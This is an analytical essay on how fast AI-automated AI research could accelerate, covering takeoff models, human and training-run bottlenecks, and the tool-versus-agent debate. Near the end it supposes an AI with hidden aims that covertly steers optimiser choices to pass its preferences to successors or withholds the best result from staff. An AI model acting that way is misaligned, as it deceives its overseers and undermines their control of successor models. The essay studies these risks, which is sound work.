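Faster AI research doesn't have to make AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help researchers improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. Their condition for acceleration depends only on the narrow ones. Models could improve faster and faster at optimizing code while their ability to manage a company improved no faster than before.

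Gains may be uneven within AI research too. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost from $100 million to $55 million, which raises overall efficiency by 82%. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to $50.5 million, a further gain of 9%. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other process.

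Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think AI is likely to cause some. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network. Some of the easier targets also leave little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

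Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even fully automated AI research wouldn't quickly lead to an AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems get good at what they can practise.
2. For most valuable tasks, laboratories have descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task step by step.
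3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulations don't help either, because a laboratory can't tell whether a simulation of something it doesn't understand is accurate.
5. So models will have to gain most abilities by working in the real world, at the speed of the real world.

Training a model on internet strategy advice for a board game such as Dominion teaches it to write convincing advice, not necessarily to win. Programming is an exception, since the text of a program is the finished work. But even in programming, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. A laboratory that relied on such tests could see its scores rise sharply while its models' real abilities improved much less.

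The point about missing data is persuasive for jobs such as negotiating, where success depends on how other people react. It would apply equally to an AI with goals of its own, which would still have to practice negotiating to become great at it.

The argument is weaker if an AI can learn quickly on the job. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that narrow research might lead to algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep updating a model while people use it. Such a model could be released knowing little about most jobs and learn them quickly. Reed doubts that a laboratory could recognise a good learning algorithm without a wide range of real problems to try it on. But the laboratory could at least test how quickly a model learns unfamiliar games, programming languages or branches of mathematics, and those tests might be varied enough.

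His objection also largely doesn't apply to the research loop, because AI research is one field where models can practise and get quick feedback. If he is right, AI research could accelerate sharply while most of the models' other abilities lagged behind.

### Can a loop with people in it amplify itself?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the loop much as an epidemiologist treats an infection. AI research amplifies itself if his reproduction number is above 1, which means that each gain leads to a larger one, as with Yudkowsky's k:

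reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI would raise research productivity if the laboratory could use all of the AI's help. Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that help that gets through checking, training and deployment and improves the next model. The last term, σ, is how quickly progress gets harder. If we measure capability as the logarithm of software efficiency, χa equals λe in the growth model and σ equals β, so the reproduction number equals r × e.

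A laboratory can have higher closure than one whose AI agents are more autonomous. Suppose two laboratories both have a = 3 and σ = 2. In the first, people approve every change, but they are quick and choose well, so 80% of the potential gain reaches the next model. The reproduction number is 3 × 0.8 ÷ 2 = 1.2, so improvements amplify themselves. In the second, agents work without supervision, but so many of their results fail the final tests that only half of the potential gain reaches the next model. The reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, so each improvement leads to a smaller one.

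Removing people can therefore weaken the loop if they were catching mistakes that would have ruined a training run. But people can also become the bottleneck. Burtsev allows closure to fall as the amount of work increases, since reviewers who keep up with a hundred proposals a week may not keep up with ten thousand. The laboratory with careful reviewers would drop below 1 if the share of successful improvements fell from 80% to 60%.

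Fast progress isn't a reliable sign of self-amplification. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up research without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory could double its pace this way and still depend on outside inputs for every further increase. Even AI assistance can bring real gains while the reproduction number stays below 1, as in the 30% row of the table. A laboratory that has only just passed 1 may look ordinary, because the amplification is weak at first and takes time to feed back into research. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is evidence of strong feedback, but it doesn't show that the reproduction number is above 1.

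Self-amplification can also end. As researchers exhaust an approach, σ rises and the reproduction number falls, until somebody finds an approach with more room for improvement. Burtsev simulates several such cases, including one in which the number rises slightly above 1 and drops back before AI reaches the human level. Nobody has directly measured a or the other main quantities, so he chose values to illustrate what could happen. The simulations show that these outcomes are possible, but not how likely each one is.

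A group of laboratories can pass the threshold even if none of them does so alone. Suppose an improvement of size 1 at either of two laboratories leads to a further improvement of 0.7 at the same laboratory and 0.4 at its rival, which reads the published results, hires some of the staff or uses the same tools. Each laboratory alone has a reproduction number of 0.7, but the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1, because the total improvement grows from 1 to 1.1 in the next round and 1.21 in the one after.

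This gives some support to Hanson's view that progress depends on a large community, but it also means that such a community could collectively produce an explosion. Greater secrecy would weaken the links between laboratories, unless it also helped each laboratory make better use of its own discoveries. An assessment of a single company, like METR's study of Anthropic, could find no self-amplification there even if the whole industry had passed the threshold.

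## How fast would a takeoff be with humans and training runs in the loop?

A laboratory that passes the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration might leave human researchers far behind in ten weeks or in ten years. Much of the difference depends on how long people take to choose experiments, review results and approve the next step, and on how long each new model takes to train. Shortening one of these delays wouldn't shorten the other, so it is easiest to work out each separately and then combine them.

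### How much time do people add?

Suppose a project takes 100 days of human work, and AI learns to do 90 of those days' work 100 times as fast. The automated part now takes 0.9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the whole project takes 10.9 days and goes about nine times as fast as before. In general:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI does, counted by the time people used to spend on it, and s is how many times faster AI does it. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper by Gene Amdahl. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) cites it as a hard upper bound on what computers can gain from working in parallel, because some steps have to wait for others. The same arithmetic applies when AI has to wait for people:

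| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 10,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

If people keep a tenth of the work, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however quick the AI becomes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws a similar distinction. Capability, which corresponds roughly to f, is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency, which corresponds roughly to s, is how much research AI gets out of each unit of computing on those tasks. A laboratory whose models became more efficient without learning any new tasks would soon gain very little, as the top row of the table shows.

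But the formula treats the list of tasks as fixed, so it overstates how much people slow the work when a laboratory can change the list. Researchers choose carefully among twenty ideas when each takes a week to code. If AI can code all twenty in an afternoon and there are enough chips for small trials, the team can skip most of the choosing. People can also check a sample of the work instead of all of it, as Anthropic's staff already do with the transcripts that monitors flag. And they can review yesterday's results while agents work on today's, so their hours no longer add to the total time.

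Humans can also be a tighter bottleneck than they appear. Automation creates new human work, such as reviewing the code that Claude writes. It is also easy to confuse the share of tasks that AI can do with the share of time those tasks took. If AI can do 99 tasks out of 100, but the last one used to take a third of the time, research can't go more than three times as fast.

Another problem is that AI also helps with the work that people lead, which f leaves out if it counts only the work that AI leads. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. If f were 26%, even infinitely fast AI would speed up research by only 35%, yet METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. The two figures measure different things, but AI's help with the work that people lead could explain the gap. If that work went about one and a half times as fast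 and the other 26% took no time, research as a whole would go twice as fast.

How strictly the formula applies depends on how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI firms to estimate that extra labour could replace almost no computing if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Human decisions may be easier to replace than chips, since a laboratory can often try both options instead of choosing between them, but that uses more chips.

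### Would there be a jump when the last human step goes?

The formula helps explain an old disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump once people were out of the loop. As long as people do some of the work, they limit how fast research goes, and the AI's speed is mostly wasted. In the right-hand column of the table, research goes 99 times as fast when AI does 99% of the work and 10,000 times as fast when it does all of it.

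Christiano argued in 2018 that before there is an AI that is very good at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre AI will already have sped up research by the time the better one arrives, so the curve will be smoother. In terms of the formula, s rises along with f:

- AI does half the work at twice human speed, and research goes 1.3 times as fast.
- AI does 90% of the work at five times human speed, and research goes 3.6 times as fast.
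- AI does 99% of the work at nine times human speed, and research goes 8.3 times as fast.
- AI does all the work at ten times human speed, and research goes 10 times as fast.

Removing the last people then adds only about 20%. So the size of the jump depends on how much faster AI is than people at the rest of the research when it takes over the last human step. Christiano is right if AI is ten times as fast, and Yudkowsky is right if it is thousands of times as fast.

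Events so far fit Christiano's account of the early stages. Models that are far from being able to build a successor on their own have apparently already doubled the pace at one laboratory. Evidence about s is much thinner and comes from a single case, in which Claude diagnosed Anthropic's crashing training jobs roughly ten times as fast as people usually would, measured in working days. s could be far higher by the time people leave the loop.

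A smooth takeoff can still be fast. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes this point about a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he made a similar prediction about AI laboratories, where he expected AI to first make staff five times as productive and, not long afterwards, to be able to do all of their work. By the formula, a fivefold gain means that AI already does at least 80% of the work, so he expected AI to become able to do the last fifth fairly quickly.

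AI researchers still disagree about how fast a takeoff would be. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, mostly from leading AI companies and universities. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually makes discoveries, but the interviewees disagreed about what comes next. A researcher at a leading company thought that once models could evaluate their own answers well enough, human time would stop being a major constraint. Another company researcher objected to this all-or-nothing view, thinking the change was gradual and already under way. A professor expected that when people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means".

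Of the 25 researchers in the study, those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Company researchers see unreleased models, which is a reason to take their views seriously, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. If they are right, choosing what to try will probably be the last step that needs people. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and some were chosen because they had written about self-improving AI, so the study isn't a poll of the field.

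### Why does the length of a cycle matter?

Even with no humans in the loop, each new model has to be trained before it can help develop the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time", and in August 2026 he showed that it determines whether growth can reach infinity in finite time.

His clearest example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. All the doublings fit into four years, and by then computers are infinitely fast.

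If nobody can design and manufacture a new generation of chips in less than three months, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months, 3 months and so on. After four years, when Solomonoff's computers would be infinitely fast, these computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed rises sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite.

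Ord's theorem states this in general. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle and A the AI's capability. Then A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these are true:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- A eventually passes every finite level as the number of cycles grows.

The cycle times have a finite sum only if the cycles shrink quickly enough. Cycles of twelve months, six, four, three and so on shrink too slowly. If the sum is finite, infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, so capability grows without limit in that time even if each cycle adds only one point.

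If each round of improvement takes a fixed amount of time, growth can't become infinite in finite time, however much the gains increase from round to round. Under the equation dy/dt = y², y reaches infinity in finite time because every improvement takes effect immediately. If the same gains arrive in steps, one per unit of time, y goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is super-exponential, but y is still finite at any date because only finitely many steps have happened by then, each adding a finite amount.

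With a three-month cycle, those five steps would take 15 months, and the difference between 3.3 million and infinity would hardly matter in practice. The theorem therefore rules out the most extreme curves but doesn't show that a takeoff would be slow. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Ord thinks the length of the improvement cycle is very unlikely to shrink to zero. Some feedback loops take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Improving pretraining takes months, and redesigning the program around a model can take seconds. He suggests that progress might first speed up as AI takes over the research and shortens the cycle. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth would settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, provided each cycle still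 multiplied capability by the same factor. Growth would then level off as AI approached some limit. Ord suggests that governments might require laboratories to report how long their cycle takes.

### How fast can a single improvement spread?

Burtsev derives a similar limit from his reproduction number, which is above 1 when each gain leads to a larger one. However much research a laboratory does in each cycle, a small gain can't grow faster than this:

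maximum growth rate of a small gain = ln(reproduction number) ÷ cycle length

With a reproduction number of 2 and a three-month cycle, the gain can at most double in each of the year's four cycles. This limits the growth rate to about 2.8 per year, or sixteenfold growth over the year. If a discovery puts a laboratory 1% ahead of where it would otherwise have been, the lead can grow to about 16% in a year. More chips or researchers would bring the laboratory closer to this limit but would not raise it.

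A program that edits its own code could have a much shorter cycle. If each cycle took six hours, the same reproduction number would let a gain grow sixteenfold in a day. This is why the seed AI picture led to forecasts of weeks or hours. But in Burtsev's model, shortening the cycle doesn't raise the reproduction number. If the number is a half, each gain leads to one half as large, so a program with a six-hour cycle would make more than 99% of its possible gains within two days and then improve very little. EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine both changed their own code in short cycles, and neither came close to a takeoff. Ord doubts that a fixed model could take off by redesigning the program around it, because that program is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

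Post-training falls between these cases because it improves a model without starting again from scratch. Suppose a laboratory does this every two weeks and each gain leads to another 1.2 times as large. After a year, or 26 updates, a gain could grow about 115-fold, compared with sixteenfold for the three-month cycle with a reproduction number of 2, so frequent small improvements can outdo rare large ones. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training as a possible way around long training runs, which can take three months or more, but say it is unclear how far it can go. Nobody knows how many rounds a model can go through before it needs new pretraining to get much better.

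A long cycle also doesn't set a minimum length for a takeoff. In one of Burtsev's simulations, an improvement in AI takes half a year to improve research, yet AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in 0.45 years. Earlier gains have already made research so fast that the transition finishes before the newest improvements can contribute. Without any feedback, the same transition takes 72 years. These numbers are only illustrative, and with weaker feedback the transition takes from under 3 years to 53 years.

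### Do long training runs prevent an explosion?

Davidson examined this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He estimated that after full automation, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. If laboratories must also train each model from scratch, research and training must both take half as long for the whole cycle to go twice as fast. The first five doublings halve the research time. The laboratory can use a sixth to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Acceleration then takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer.

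This calculation lets training runs get shorter as research speeds up. They might still be long if full automation came suddenly, so Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model of that case. In it, software efficiency is already doubling about once a month, or roughly ten times as fast as when he wrote. The table gives the time from full automation until capability goes to infinity:

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
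|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

A 100-day training run makes the explosion take roughly three times as long. Davidson concluded that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about three months when AI research becomes fully automated. He made an exception for large gains from post-training or from running existing models more efficiently. The spreadsheet doesn't include these gains.

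He calls this a rough research note, and the spreadsheet model has a problem near the end. It lets each new algorithm improve a continuing training run as soon as somebody finds it, so there is no shortest possible cycle, and capability can go to infinity. If every AI model had to finish a run of some minimum length before it could help with research, Ord's theorem would rule that out, and the later part of a real explosion would be slower than in the spreadsheet.

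Davidson's two calculations also link training time to the argument about the last human step. In Christiano's gradual takeoff, laboratories have years to shorten their training runs before people leave the loop, so the runs barely delay the final stage. Yudkowsky's sudden jump would more likely start while runs still take months, which would slow it unless the AI could improve without them.

### Can millions of AI researchers work at once?

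Chan and colleagues estimate that a laboratory with no people in the loop would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million, allowing for error. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. To get this number, Chan and colleagues divided the amount of text that a company's models can produce in a day by the amount an AI agent produces while doing a researcher's daily work. OpenAI's computers could generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and an agent uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a person up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models.

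Standard growth models put no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there must be one. Today's engineers couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many worked on it, because they would need several rounds of changes and tests.

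Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives two reasons why AI research has the same problem. First, some computations have to wait for others to finish. A series of ten three-day experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, takes 30 days whether the laboratory has ten researchers or ten million. Second, the researchers have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and avoid repeating them.

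Better tools can let more researchers work usefully at the same time. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents already does this. Whether research explodes depends partly on how fast such tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard models are right. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, research still explodes, but it takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may speed up growth without making it keep accelerating.

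Trammell thinks automating research will probably still lead to an explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. But this would be a large, one-time improvement, and the number of copies could keep growing afterward. Nobody has measured how large a team of agents can usefully get. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of agents to find the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work.

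*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes the stronger position that new insights come one after another, so extra copies don't help at all. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could still get through a year's worth of insights in a few days, but only because each step would be quicker. The claim that copies don't help seems too strong. If each approach has a 1% chance of working, a hundred researchers trying different approaches have a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, provided their chances are independent. Copies of one model make similar mistakes, so their chance would be lower, but still better than 1%. The argument is more convincing for a series of insights that build on each other, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the experiments between them.

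### What do the forecasts assume?

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. They use the growth equation with historical estimates of its parameters, which imply that each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and after nine doublings, or 17 months, the pace is more than ten times what it was.

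The result holds only if returns to research stay as high as those estimates and nothing else slows progress. The calculation leaves out training time and limits on chips and data. By the ninth doubling, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks, so a three-month training run would take as long as six doublings at that pace. If the sequence continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into less than two months, so something would have to slow it down soon after the ninth.

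The calculation also uses the implausibly high λ of 1.4 from those estimates. With a λ of 0.9 and the same returns to research effort, each doubling would take 84% as long as the last, and progress would reach the tenfold pace after about 25 months. That is still fast, but it is eight months later than with a λ of 1.4, and the data hardly determine λ.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. These figures rest on their own judgements about how much full automation speeds up research at first, how quickly returns diminish, and how much room software has to improve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also allows in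 its model for AIs that do research to develop better "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try. Better choices could then speed up progress even if adding more copies of the AIs no longer helped much.

These forecasts contain little about how human work and training time combine. Suppose each new model takes nine months of research followed by three months of training. If AI does 90% of the research 100 times as fast as people, the research takes about one month and the whole cycle takes four. Removing the remaining people cuts the research to less than three days, but the cycle still takes just over three months. Removing them would shorten the cycle by a larger proportion if training were faster. With two weeks of training, the cycle would fall from about six and a half weeks to two and a half.

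The table compares a seed AI with the two kinds of laboratory. Its speeds assume that nobody deliberately pauses the work.

| | Generation time | Main bottleneck | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed AI | Minutes to hours | Finding more improvements in its own code without training a new model | Days or weeks if each gain leads to a larger one, and otherwise an early stall |
| Fully automated laboratory | Perhaps weeks for post-training, and about three months for a new model until training gets faster | Training runs, chips, and experiments that depend on earlier results | A tenfold pace within one and a half to two years if returns stay high and no other bottleneck appears, and probably no explosion in under ten months if training still takes three |
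| Human-led loop | Training time plus the time people spend on choices and reviews | Human work that the laboratory can't skip, sample or do alongside the rest | At most ten times as fast while people keep a tenth of the original work, and about three times as fast if training also takes three months of a year-long cycle |

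## Does automating the last human steps require goal-directed AI?

The fastest kind of takeoff requires AI to take over the decisions that people in a laboratory still make, and there is a serious argument that only a goal-directed agent could do this. Anyone trying to build a better model has to pick experiments for what they might reveal, work out why some fail and change course, all of which means choosing actions for their expected effects. On this view, AI tools that assist researchers would be enough for the human-led loop, but the much faster automated loop would need a goal-directed agent, as in the seed AI picture.

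The argument is that research without people requires an AI that plans towards outcomes, and that such an AI will have goals of its own. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

### Can a tool improve itself?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in 2012 to the assumption that advanced AI would be an agent. Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A "tool" in his sense works in two steps:

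1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data.
2. Show people that action, along with its likely results and the alternatives.

Like a tool, an agent first works out which action to take, but it then carries out that action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate working out an action from carrying it out, so even an AI far more capable than people could run as a tool. Drexler's bounded services have much in common with this design.

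Karnofsky also applied the idea to self-improvement. He argued that engineers could put a tool into a process that improves it for a set number of rounds, or until it reaches a chosen level of intelligence, and then stops and delivers a new tool. He therefore rejected the claim that a self-improving AI must be an agent.

Yudkowsky (2012) answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that leaving out the last step changes less than it seems to. He points out that on hard problems nobody can list every possible action and score it. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20. A planner that improved on this work would have to do original computer science and write its own code before it could recommend anything. Like an agent, it would need a model of the world, a way to search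 for plans and an understanding of what its user wants.

He also doubted that people could check the advice. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search through billions of positions. AI researchers can partly avoid this problem by trying the advice out. They don't have to understand why a new training method works to see that it reaches the same score in less time. But the method might also give the model a flaw that nobody tests for.

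Karnofsky's tool would slow down a fast loop because people have to act on its recommendations. He allowed for people to drop particular review steps in data collection once experience showed that the process worked. If they dropped the review steps in every part of the research, the tool would be running the research by itself.

The tool might even recommend automating the last human steps. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of the resources its owner can use, and perhaps the best one. If a laboratory asks for the quickest way to build a better model on its budget, the correct answer may be to let the AI run the experiments without waiting for approval. The tool can give that answer without wanting anything.

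### Do agents learn better than tools?

Before this debate, Yudkowsky had claimed that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals "in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what to learn and pick one answer out of a vast number. Karnofsky found this argument vague. The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave a much more detailed version of it in 2016.

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents act and learn better than tool AIs. They act better partly because they don't have to wait for people, and because people eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong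 square. Researchers could also start to make results worse once AI has better judgement than they do. It doesn't yet, at least on Anthropic's test, where models improved on a researcher's strong choices only about 20% of the time.

The claim about learning matters more here. A learner that can choose its examples needs far fewer of them. Suppose a training run fails if a certain setting is above some cut-off between 0 and 1. Finding the cut-off to within a thousandth takes about a thousand tests at random settings. If we can choose the settings, we can test the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the cut-off, and repeat. Ten tests are then enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For a permitted error of ε, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log₂(1/ε). Gwern finds similar gains when a system chooses how long to compute, how much to change its weights after an error, or how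 to design a network.

An AI can also produce new data by acting. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which took it to about the level of a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in the human games. An AI trained only to predict research notes has nobody better than the best researchers to learn from, and learning from the results of its own actions is one way around that limit.

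Gwern makes a strong case for letting AI choose what to try, but this argument doesn't show that the AI needs standing goals, because Gwern uses "agent" very broadly. The halving procedure chooses each test for what it will teach the learner, yet it is a few lines of code whose only purpose is to find the cut-off. AlphaGo planned many moves ahead, but only to win the current game.

Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose not to act and then perform exactly as the tool would, so it never has to do worse, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help. The proof compares the best agent with the best tool, but an intelligence explosion only requires a system good enough to keep the loop accelerating. Competition may still favour agents, as Gwern expects, so an agent might run the first fully automated loop even if a tool could have done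 it.

### Is designing an experiment a kind of planning?

In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated the AI researcher Richard Ngo about whether an AI could be much better than people at science without pursuing goals in the world. Ngo thought it could. Yudkowsky conceded that a program might become superhuman at proving theorems without being an agent, if a separate procedure directed its search and a computer checked the proofs. He thought science was harder because people have to judge the answers, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments to test them. He considered designing experiments a kind of planning, since the AI has to search for a set-up whose consequences will distinguish between the hypotheses.

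Suppose a training run with a new method crashes, and there are two equally likely explanations. Either the method changes the weights by too much at each step, or it suffers from rounding errors. Researchers consider halving the step size and running it again. If large steps were the cause, the new run has a 10% chance of crashing, and if rounding errors were, it has a 90% chance. Whatever happens, one explanation rises from 50% to 90%. In bits, the researchers expect to gain:

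information = 1 − (−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.53

Halving the step size is a better experiment than training a small model for longer. If the longer run has a 30% chance of crashing under either explanation, whether it crashes is not evidence for either one.

Yudkowsky is right that this means choosing an action for its consequences. But a fixed formula determines the choice from predictions alone, and a predictor could supply the probabilities without favouring any result.

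The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system along these lines in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Its developers would train it to understand the world, not to act in it. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it for research into smarter AI, which they consider particularly dangerous to attempt with agents. On their account, a system without goals could help build its more capable successors. But they present it as a tool for human researchers, which leaves open whether a loop without people could rely on it. If a program repeatedly asked the Scientist AI which experiment to run and then ran it, the two together would be planning research, though neither would be doing so alone.

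Yudkowsky made a similar point about a planner that Ngo had imagined. It would take a description of a situation, possibly hypothetical, and a goal, and write a plan for getting from one to the other. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was possible in principle and might be somewhat safer. But he argued that if somebody described the real world to it and added a line of code to carry out the plan, it would become the dangerous kind of agent. He was equally unimpressed by relying on text prediction, because a simulator that predicts what a brilliant planner would write has to reproduce the planning.

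These arguments show that research still involves planning whatever we call the system that does it, but they don't show that the planner has goals of its own. In Ngo's example, someone types in the goal. A planner that is one line of code away from being an agent is a serious safety problem, but a laboratory could still use it to run the loop with goals that people supply.

Yudkowsky argued for a closer connection, based on how AI systems are trained. In his analogy, a system that learns to drive red cars very well can also drive blue ones, because the skill is the same. He thought that whatever a system learned in order to solve very hard scientific problems would likewise be useful for outwitting people and gaining power. Existing training methods, he argued, would probably find one general way of solving problems before they found separate solutions to thousands of them, though he wrote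 that "very very little is universally necessary". He also distinguished goals from the feedback loop. In a later conversation with Ngo, he called consequentialism, his word for choosing actions by their outcomes, and recursive self-improvement "very different notions".

Ngo replied that these abilities occur together in humans because of how we evolved. Evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and competing with one another, and did very little to make them good at science. Training a network on science would reverse the emphasis, so he expected AI to become superhuman at research well before it was superhuman at seeking power. He imagined a system that could run experiments for hours or days but lost track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nothing in its training had rewarded a longer memory. A later write-up, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, started from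 the observation that AI had met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with systems far less general than people had thought necessary.

Today's models look much like the ones Ngo imagined. They can do research tasks that take a person hours or days, but people often have to step in. Yudkowsky correctly suspected that making models like GPT-3 larger wouldn't produce a truly general AI, because they hadn't learned to solve problems deeply. Laboratories have since added a great deal of training that rewards models for succeeding at tasks. That makes Ngo's argument less reassuring for the future, because he expected models to lack long-term planning if developers didn't train them for it, and developers now have strong reason to do so. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, which it couldn't do if it lost track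 of its work after a week.

### One job, three kinds of system

Improving a training optimiser shows what each kind of system adds. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. In the one-weight model from the discussion of automatic differentiation, the weight was 2, the best value was 4, and the error had a slope of −36. The simplest optimiser multiplies the slope by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. A step size of 0.01 moves the weight only to 2.36, while 0.1 moves it to 5.6, well past the best value. Better optimisers take large steps without overshooting. Suppose a laboratory's current optimiser takes 1,000 hours to train a model to a certain standard, and the staff want one that takes 900.

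*A question-answering predictor inside a fixed search program.* An engineer writes a program that does the following:

1. Ask the predictor for 1,000 possible optimisers.
2. Ask it how likely each one is to meet the target, given the results so far.
3. Try the 20 most promising in small training runs.
4. Record the results and repeat until the budget runs out.

The predictor answers each question separately and has no plan. The search could well find a better optimiser, since AlphaEvolve has improved Google's kernels with a similar cycle of proposals and tests. If a candidate fails, the program moves on to the next. But if the winners do 15% better in small runs and no better in large ones, the program will keep searching for optimisers that do well in small runs until an engineer notices the problem and rewrites the program. The engineer could add a step that queries the predictor about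 what is wrong with the search and changes the program accordingly. The laboratory would then need the engineer less, but the predictor and the program would together form a task-directed system.

In a task-directed system, the staff give the AI the target, a budget and a deadline. The AI finds that small runs are misleading and designs an experiment to test whether the cause is the number of examples the model processes at once. It tries another approach when the first one fails. When an optimiser meets the target, the AI reports the result and stops. It has chosen a direction, designed experiments and recovered from failure without a goal that outlasts the job.

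Suppose the AI has its own aims and favours a future in which systems like itself control more computing power. It can do everything the task-directed system does, and people might not notice a difference for a while. Its aims would affect the choices that the job leaves open. Between two equally fast optimisers, it might pick the one more likely to pass its preferences on to the next model, or it might keep the best one to itself. Neither choice would speed up training. Its aims could help the research if they led it to do useful things nobody had asked for, such as pointing out that better data would now save more time than a better optimiser.

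### How broad can a task be?

A narrow task, such as speeding up an optimiser, doesn't include checking whether the team is working on the right problem. But the staff can assign a broader task, such as finding and making the change that would most improve the next model. The AI then has to weigh improving the optimiser against improving the data. In principle, the staff could also ask it to build the best successor it can and give that successor the same instruction. The written instruction would give the loop a permanent direction without any model needing a goal of its own.

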